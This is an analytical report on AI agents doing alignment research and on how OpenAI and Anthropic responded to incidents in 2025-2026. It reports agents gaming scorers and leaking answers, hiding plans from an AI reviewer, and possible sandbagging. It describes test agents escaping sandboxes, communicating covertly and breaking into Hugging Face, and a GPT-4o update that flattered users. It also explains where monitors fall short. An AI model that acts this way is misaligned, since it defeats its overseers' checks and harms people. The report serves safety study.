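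Failed trials mostly stay private. The public learned about OpenAI's unreleased watermark from a newspaper, and about Anthropic's 44% refusal rate from a paper that also presented a better version. Published results therefore look too good, even if each is reported honestly. Suppose a company tests ten filters, each with a true false-alarm rate of 0.4%, on separate samples of 5,000 conversations. The expected number of false alarms is 20 per filter, but the filter with the fewest would typically have about 13. If the company publishes only that filter's result, it will report a rate of 0.26% for a filter whose true rate is 0.4%.

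## Experiments in which AI systems do the safety research

In *automated safety research*, AI systems propose, run and analyse most of the experiments, while people choose the problem and set the rules. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that models already help to develop their successors and asks whether they can help safety researchers as much. AI systems can try 150 methods in two days, and when a company publishes only its best result, the bias grows with the number of attempts.

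AI systems that do safety research can produce results in days, but a developer can use a result only if it works on the developer's own model at a tolerable cost and someone can check it.

### Training a strong model with a weak model's labels

If AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them, those people will have to train them with judgements that are partly wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Ideally, the student ends up as good as if all the labels had been correct. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered:

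PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, reaching 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They used a total of 800 agent-hours, and computing and model use cost about $18,000.

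Each agent had its own sandbox, tools for training models, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that scored its predictions. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches and made slower progress. A fixed workflow also made the results worse, because it led agents to run full experiments before trying their ideas in small tests.

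One method, which scored 0.78, estimated how likely each of the weak model's labels was to be right. It prompted the strong model for its own answers in several ways, learned where the weak model tended to be wrong, and corrected the labels accordingly.

The team then tried two of the agents' methods on the new tasks of judging solutions to maths and coding problems. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there.

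In the trial closest to a developer's needs, the team applied the label-correcting method, rather than the one that had scored 0.97, to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training systems. The best version improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. Sonnet 4's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for these preferences too crudely, so a better attempt might work. They add that a production method also has to suit the company's hardware and existing software, and the PGR doesn't measure whether it does.

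The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct, so it didn't need the teacher. On the coding task, agents worked out which models had written which solutions and which of those models were usually right, or ran the code. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction, submitting again and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they closed some loopholes, the agents found others.

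The team used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game. But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some of the 0.97 score may come from tuning to the test. The best method's success on maths and coding is better evidence that it works, at least on small models.

### Repairing ten known failures

A developer more often has a model with a known fault and wants training that removes it. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten faults and tested the repairs more widely.

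| Failure | What the model does wrong | Test the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | Questions with false assumptions and repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in data or tool output | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
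| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Asserts under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | New situations that reward lying |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
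| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Cases under European data-protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the research literature. Five more agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours searching for a remedy. Before each experiment, an agent wrote a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't revise the paper after seeing the result. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. Approved methods were used to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip.

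The agents knew which three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) would decide the score, but they never saw the questions. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the training had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The team combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n shares together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 32%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. If any share was zero or negative, the combined score was zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

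The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the unseen test. The repairs still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The team also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the tested model. The worst behaviour is graded from 1 (safe) to 10. For prompt injection, the best method cut the grade from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to a perfect 1. For deception, the best method cut it from 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the way, although it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A deception method from the middle of the benchmark ranking did just as well on Petri as the top-ranked one. Beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores apparently brought little improvement in behaviour, though the team compared only four methods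 for each of the two failures.

The repairs also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. The agents' methods had to pass tests of general knowledge, maths and following instructions, but the check rejected only clear declines. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and for five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 test prompts, any one of these falls could be chance. But if the training had made no difference, the probability of all ten scores falling would be roughly one in a thousand, or somewhat higher because some of the tests share a base model. Anthropic's summary says the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", while the paper says they "largely" preserved them. A developer whose customers write detailed instructions could find this decline too large to accept.

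The paper's claims have become more cautious since its first version, which was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a plan for a training method, which Chen's team then carried out. They earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use.

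The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. These figures compare the agents' best work with typical human work. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

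Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The scoring made this a severe handicap, since a good plan got zero if it failed to improve one benchmark, and the person who wrote it never found out. An agent could see the zero and try something else, about 150 times. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

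The best of 150 attempts also benefits from luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of five points, the top one would look about 13 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and add that researchers at the leading developers, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

The experiment is more informative about how to divide the work between people and agents. For deception, the best human plan and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, but the agents could keep refining their method. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help, since 30 runs that did so performed about as well as 30 that didn't. People had still chosen the failures, models and benchmarks, and without those the agents would have had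 nothing to improve.

### Trying it on a Claude model

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial safety training but not most of the safety training Anthropic gives its products. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%.

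A developer could fairly easily use a result like this by adding the examples to its post-training. But the 65% comes from the same audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on. The small number of examples is also less impressive than it looks, because the audit covered only ten failures and Anthropic's full training has to address many more. Developers also put models through a lot of reinforcement learning, and the team didn't test whether the repair would last through it.

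The agents produced findings within days, but Anthropic's summary doesn't mention any released model that uses one of their methods. Anthropic says that automated safety training "could become practical in the near term" and plans more work on production-grade models.

### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running that model the main questions of two unpublished papers, then asked people who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that works with tables. Only the first is close to safety research, but both require the judgement that open safety problems need.

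Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for its experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but they did none of the research engineering. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who responded expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

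The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas. But the agents dropped these after small tests, often on data the agents had invented or picked by hand. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent failed to build a detector, then argued that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

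The agents also had an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed to run a better experiment or start over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. In a repeat of the data question, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but it used up its budget in just over two days.

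Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI systems had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach after spending months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what it can do in frontier AI research.

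Still, the contrast with the August study is striking because both studies used the same model. In the August study, Chen and colleagues defined success in advance, and their agents learned after each attempt whether they had come closer to it. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they decided badly. People did much of the hard thinking in the August study when they wrote the benchmarks, so the agents didn't have to do it.

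### Why checking becomes the slow step

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in safety research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. As in the timing example, faster research can lengthen the whole process if more of the proposed fixes fail validation.

One reason they fail is that a search improves whatever is being measured. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues let agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% on a second and minus 12% on a third, where the training had made the model worse. The agents hadn't cheated, but they had found a method that worked for one set of questions, and a developer who saw only the first result would have approved it.

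Refusing more requests is another easy way to score well on safety. In week-long runs on two larger open models, the team rejected any method that made the model refuse noticeably more harmless requests. On one of the models, the highest-scoring method reached 48 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 22. Without the check, the agents would have delivered the method that scored 48, and the developer might have learned about the extra refusals from customer complaints.

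Some agents also broke the rules. An AI monitor read the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery". Others made their training data imitate the format of a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from a cheating attempt.

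The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, and Anthropic warns that future models may not do so. Developers who accidentally penalise written reasoning in training, as Anthropic has done, could therefore also weaken their checks on automated research.

The amount of output is also a problem. At an hour each, reading 1,601 short papers would take one person about 40 working weeks, without repeating any experiments. If the score is trustworthy, people need to read only the top-scoring work. Wen and colleagues found it much quicker to understand and verify their agents' solutions than to invent them, though they expect both to get harder if agents optimise only for results. If the score isn't trustworthy, people must read far more of the output or have another AI system sort it.

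That second system also needs checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewer was right to reject every draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. In the August study, the monitor and most of the agents it watched were copies of the same model, so they may have shared blind spots.

### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents help to align their successors. They set aside the dangers that the agents sabotage the work or that nobody finds a solution, and argue that the research could still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Some alignment research tasks have no clear criterion of success, and for many of these, human judgement isn't good enough to catch mistakes. The developer could become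 confident in a model that isn't safe, which is worse than knowing that the research has failed, because a developer who knows can stop.

More studies don't necessarily solve this. If each of 20 studies has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it is extremely unlikely that most of them are. But if all 20 rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that they are all wrong, and their agreement would look just as convincing. Agents built on the same model and reading the same literature may well share assumptions. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed used the same basic technique.

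Rare failures are hard to rule out even when everyone agrees on what to look for. In the week-long runs, the team tested each version of a model in 548 conversations. If a model passed all 548, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about one in 180 such conversations. To lower that limit to one in 100,000, the team would need around 300,000 conversations without a failure.

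Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. An agent that can train and test a method in an hour gets 168 tries in a week, but only two if each test takes three days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will therefore speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

The most serious risks may have no test yet. For example, nobody can measure how often a future model will hide its intentions from its developer. Researchers can build a small model that imitates this behaviour and then remove the behaviour, but they still have to argue that the imitation resembles what a future model would do. An AI agent can write that argument in minutes, but a person checking it has no result to compare it with.

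Agents might also do safety research badly without anyone knowing why. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If others confirm this, OpenAI will need to find out whether the model lacks the skill or is withholding effort, since the results could look much the same either way.

### Which problems people can check

Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures because public tests for them already existed. They explicitly exclude harder tasks, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors or uncovering information that a model has learned but doesn't output.

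Automated research is easiest to check when people agree on the right answer and the fault is common enough to count. Prompt injection fits well, because the model either obeys the planted instruction or doesn't. Jailbreaks, claims that a source doesn't support, and giving in to pushback on factual questions are also good candidates. Privacy and social bias are harder, since people disagree about what the model should do. Power seeking and deception are harder still, because the tests can show how a model behaves in a text adventure or under pressure in a short conversation, but a developer mainly wants to know what it would do with real power and a real reason to lie.

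Reducing the compute and false alarms of safeguards such as Constitutional Classifiers would probably also be a suitable task for these agents, since both are easy to measure. Resistance to attackers who adapt is harder to score.

Tests that the agents never see catch many of the results that fit only one benchmark, but these tests have to differ from the others in the right way. On the maths and coding tasks in the weak-to-strong study, some shortcuts also worked on unseen questions that were harder or came from another source, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. Chen and colleagues designed their unseen tests to cover new situations with the same cause of failure. A repair for models that lie under pressure could pass such a test but do nothing about models that lie because a user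 tells them to.

An unseen test also stops being a fair measure once researchers use it to choose between methods, because the winner's score is then partly luck. They need another test to evaluate the winner. Chen and colleagues used their unseen test to choose methods for the Petri audits, and so treated Petri as the final test. A company that runs automated research every week would need a steady supply of new tests, and people would have to make sure that the tests measured the right thing.

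Progress on weak-to-strong supervision is easy to measure in the laboratory because the researchers have the correct labels and can calculate how much of the gap the student recovered. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution would let agents take on problems that have no score. But a developer would need that solution most for a model whose work nobody can label correctly, and without those labels the developer couldn't calculate the score used to measure the agents' progress.

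## What developers changed after failures in 2025 and 2026

Public failures show how fast a developer can act when it has every reason to hurry. After a chatbot misbehaves in front of millions of people, few employees will argue that the fix can wait, so if a fix that researchers already knew about still takes months, the cause is probably something other than reluctance. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dates about their failures in 2025 and 2026 to measure how quickly they responded, though outsiders have checked few of those dates.

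### The flattering GPT-4o update

Researchers had measured sycophancy, or flattery of the user, years before it caused a public failure. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions, and that training on human preferences didn't eliminate this. They also released their test questions. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and traced part of it to the training signal. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes scored such answers higher too.

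On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

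OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of that process. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the standard tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked it. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem.

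OpenAI watched the reaction for two days, changed the system message late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, so users had the old model back roughly five days after the release began. OpenAI didn't have to invent or validate anything for the rollback, because it still had the old model and knew how it behaved.

On 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would let problems of this kind block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. The system card for GPT-5, released that August, included results from a sycophancy test. If that card is the first documented adoption, adoption came two years and eight months after Perez and colleagues' paper. The failure occurred more than two years after the paper, and the card followed OpenAI's announcement by a little over three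 months.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped a sealed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its later announcements.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team notices, and also sees agents leaving messages for one another |
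| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test of hacking ability. They decide that the test doesn't have to stop |
| 5–6 July | After a shared service crashes, staff find that agents had taken it over. They rebuild it and close the routes they know about |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which announces a security incident on 16 July |
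| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC starts an investigation. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, cuts network access, blocks the test and discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release |
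| 29 October | OpenAI describes its wider monitoring |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes safety reviews between stages of development |

Staff began stopping the tests within five and a half hours of taking the last alert seriously. But eleven and a half days had passed since the agents regained internet access, and almost eight weeks since an internal team first saw something similar. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed warnings and failed to act on them.

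The repair of 5–6 July shows why a quick patch can fail. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later agents reached the internet again by a different route. The engineers had blocked one route, but the agents were still looking for others and telling each other what they found. The people in charge of the repair hadn't realized that the agents were communicating, although another team had noticed it in May.

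OpenAI had about six and a half weeks between that first sighting and the break-in. In July it cut network access and blocked the test within days, so it had enough time to put a crude safeguard in place before the break-in. It didn't do so mainly because the warning didn't reach someone who would act on it.

### What OpenAI could have used already

Most of the safeguards that might have helped existed before July. OpenAI was using monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal work by coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in trials after the incident, the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. A second model, which reviews risky actions for customers, would have flagged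 many of the agents' dangerous actions.

OpenAI left some safeguards off because it wanted to measure how well the models could attack software, and a filter that blocks attacks would spoil the measurement. A monitor can watch an agent without making it less capable, so it wouldn't cause that problem.

The test, ExploitGym, added to the problem. Its creators say that some of its tasks may be impossible, and before the incident, 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI could have left these tasks out, but it would have lost some information, because tasks that no current model can solve may be needed to measure the next one.

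Other remedies still needed research. At the end of August, OpenAI was building training environments to teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions during long tasks. But the incident largely fits the expert statement that existing methods could have prevented many recent failures.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour for OpenAI. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test's scorer worked. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood also saw agents pursuing a score rather than a longer-term scheme. Better tasks and rewards are therefore a sensible remedy, though they would do much less against a model with lasting plans of its own.

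The review provides little evidence of how quickly OpenAI reacted. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings of May and June and the response that began on 19 July.

### Wider monitoring and a new rule for stopping

On 27 June, OpenAI staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under a rule introduced in August, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the June failure better than a more sensitive monitor would have, since the June alert did reach people.

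Researchers also had a new reason to help with security, because OpenAI held back work that didn't meet the stricter standard until teams secured it. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that people are "unable to proceed with their workloads" in the meantime. The halt also affected safety research, so OpenAI moved that work to secured environments first.

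The 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring applies only to the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), so the total overhead rises with coverage. By the end of October, OpenAI had extended the monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and to all internal use of its coding tool Codex.

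To keep the cost down, OpenAI runs cheap probes on all traffic and sends suspicious cases to more expensive reviewers, much as Anthropic and Google do with their filters. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article on the October announcement, adds that the company also passes on a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag, because it doesn't yet know how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. If the probes missed all of an agent's misconduct, and it was spread over 50 messages that OpenAI sampled independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one reached the next reviewer.

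OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The replay is limited evidence that the monitors work, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make them better at detecting that sort of behaviour. Diario TI also points out that nobody has published an independent check. The agents had regained internet access more than three days before the break-in, so OpenAI seems to have counted the 30 minutes from a later step.

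On 18 November, four months after the incident, OpenAI described how it reviews a model's safety before the model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before release to customers. During research, when the company knows least about how the model behaves, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

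### Did the fixes hold?

An earlier failure occurred on 20 September, when an agent in a supposedly isolated training run used an overlooked network service to ask a public chatbot at least 20 questions. Its task was to identify who wrote a blog post, and it had found too little with the search tool it was given.

*Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives the times from OpenAI's report. The agent got its first answer from outside at 09:50. The monitoring system issued a top-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until about 12:34. *OpenAI עצרה אימונים לאחר שסוכן AI 'ברח' מהמעבדה*, a Hebrew news article from Srugim, reports that a mechanism meant to stop such runs automatically didn't work, so someone had to stop the run by hand.

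Detection took twelve minutes, down from eleven and a half days in July, but it wasn't reliable. When OpenAI searched its records, it found earlier attempts to get around the network limits, some of which its systems had failed to detect properly. Stopping the run took two and a half hours, compared with the 30 minutes that the August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

Isolation had improved least. In August, OpenAI described several overlapping barriers between its research systems and the internet, but a month later an agent escaped through one open service. The escape supports a claim that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made to Nolan at the start of September, that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing". This agent did much less harm than those in July, though, and never found the writer it was looking for.

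OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. It added two separate barriers, either of which alone should have prevented the escape, and abandoned the affected training run instead of resuming it. By 18 November it also had a central "Control Room" that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI built this control into the systems that run the models, so research teams no longer each have to provide their own. People still have to decide to give the order, which was the harder part in June.

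Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. In April 2025 the company had launched a model despite its testers' doubts. This time it stopped a launch because of a bad test result, though the events of that summer would have made going ahead hard to justify.

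### Anthropic's response to its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own tests. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests went back to April, so Anthropic may have taken up to three months to notice. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

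Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with the software that runs and scores them) for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of test and most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review or an improved monitor.

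During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company altered the classifier for use in training so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. Developers avoid penalising written reasoning because of the same risk.

Some of the new rules for outside testers take almost no effort to follow. Testers should check that a task can be solved, and should tell the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." In the July incidents, the models were told they did not have internet access, which was false. Anthropic suspects that the models used this statement to persuade themselves that the real systems they found were simulated.

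According to the post, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It began moving them in April, months before it knew of any of the incidents, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* presents the move as part of the response to them. Product teams also stopped developing most new features, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. Most had done so by early summer.

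### Days to stop, weeks to patch, months to rebuild

| Failure | Stopping it | First repairs | Lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 5 days from release to full rollback | 3 days to a new system message | A little over 3 months to a documented sycophancy test |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 5.5 hours from the last alert; almost 8 weeks from the first sighting | About a month to wider monitoring and stricter isolation | 3 to 4 months to the October monitoring system and the November reviews |
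| Anthropic's tests, July 2026 | No dates published | About a month from disclosure | Unfinished on 31 August |
| OpenAI's escape, September 2026 | 2.5 hours from the alert | 11 days | Under 2 months to a central stop control |

Stopping is fast because it needs only an order and a working switch, while a patch needs engineers who understand the fault. The lasting changes took months because OpenAI had to bring many separate workloads up to one standard and decide who could halt them.

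These dates also provide a rough check on the timing example, in which everything except research took five months. OpenAI took three to four months to make its lasting changes after the July break-in. It did little new research, paused training and moved staff to the work, so this is probably close to the fastest a large developer can currently make such changes. If so, a four-month window would barely be long enough for a change of this size, even if research were instant. However, these projects covered many safeguards at once, and a single filter should take less time.

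### Do developers act only after incidents?

These cases may suggest that developers adopt safeguards only after something goes wrong. Sycophancy tests had been available for more than two years. OpenAI had monitors, but they didn't cover the tests from which the agents escaped. Anthropic looked into its own tests because a rival had announced a break-in.

But Anthropic's move of engineers in April is a clear counterexample, because the company acted on a forecast. It expected capable attackers to try to steal its Mythos model, and its own use of agents had outgrown its security. The monitors that OpenAI had before July are another counterexample. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said its August changes weren't solely a response to the break-in. OpenAI would like people to believe that, but there was a second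 trigger. On 7 August, it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability, and it extended monitoring as a result.

Other measures are harder to classify. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training and changed the environments. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because faulty ones were arriving faster than staff could vet them, and it found problems in more than a tenth. Nobody outside the company had been harmed or had noticed. The claim that safeguards follow incidents is false if only public failures count as incidents, and it means very little if internal warnings like these also count, because almost every safeguard would then follow an incident.

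Anthropic has some evidence that this early work helped. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that bad environments can produce this behaviour, but not how many incidents the freeze prevented, because no released model had trained on such a high concentration of them. During vetting, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

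The evidence suggests that incidents lead developers to extend safeguards to places they had overlooked. Before July, both companies monitored much of their agents' internal work but monitored their tests poorly. Anthropic says that its spring effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Both companies may have thought of tests as a way to find danger without considering that the tests themselves could be dangerous. Their most capable models ran with the fewest safeguards in these tests.

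Even this rests on a few failures that became public and that the developers chose to describe in detail. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that count. If it is roughly right, the response to the best-known incident is little evidence of what OpenAI did after the other 79.

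## Surveys, publication counts and staffing figures

Case histories and incident reports cover only the safeguards and failures that somebody chose to write about. Surveys and counts cover many more papers, people and companies, but in less detail. Most measure expert opinion or the resources that go into safety work, such as staff and computing power.

### Expert assessments

The Singapore Consensus, which resulted from a meeting in May 2026, claims that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of research priorities from earlier reports, sent it to all participants and revised it over several rounds. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

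The claim is harder to dismiss as outside criticism because staff of the companies concerned contributed to the document. But the executive summary, where the claim appears, has no count or list of the incidents, so "many" could mean a tenth of them or nine-tenths. Prevention also looks easier in hindsight, because anyone can name the test that would have caught a chatbot's failure once it has happened, while the developer had to choose among hundreds of possible tests beforehand.

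The priorities show that closing the gap between research and practice depends on adoption for some risks and on further research for others. For sexual abuse images of children, the Singapore Consensus describes the science as "comparatively mature". Developers mainly need to agree on standards and adopt existing filters and detection tools, though safeguards for open-weight models still have to work after users retrain the models. For AI agents and for models that recognise tests, the priorities are mostly to develop better methods.

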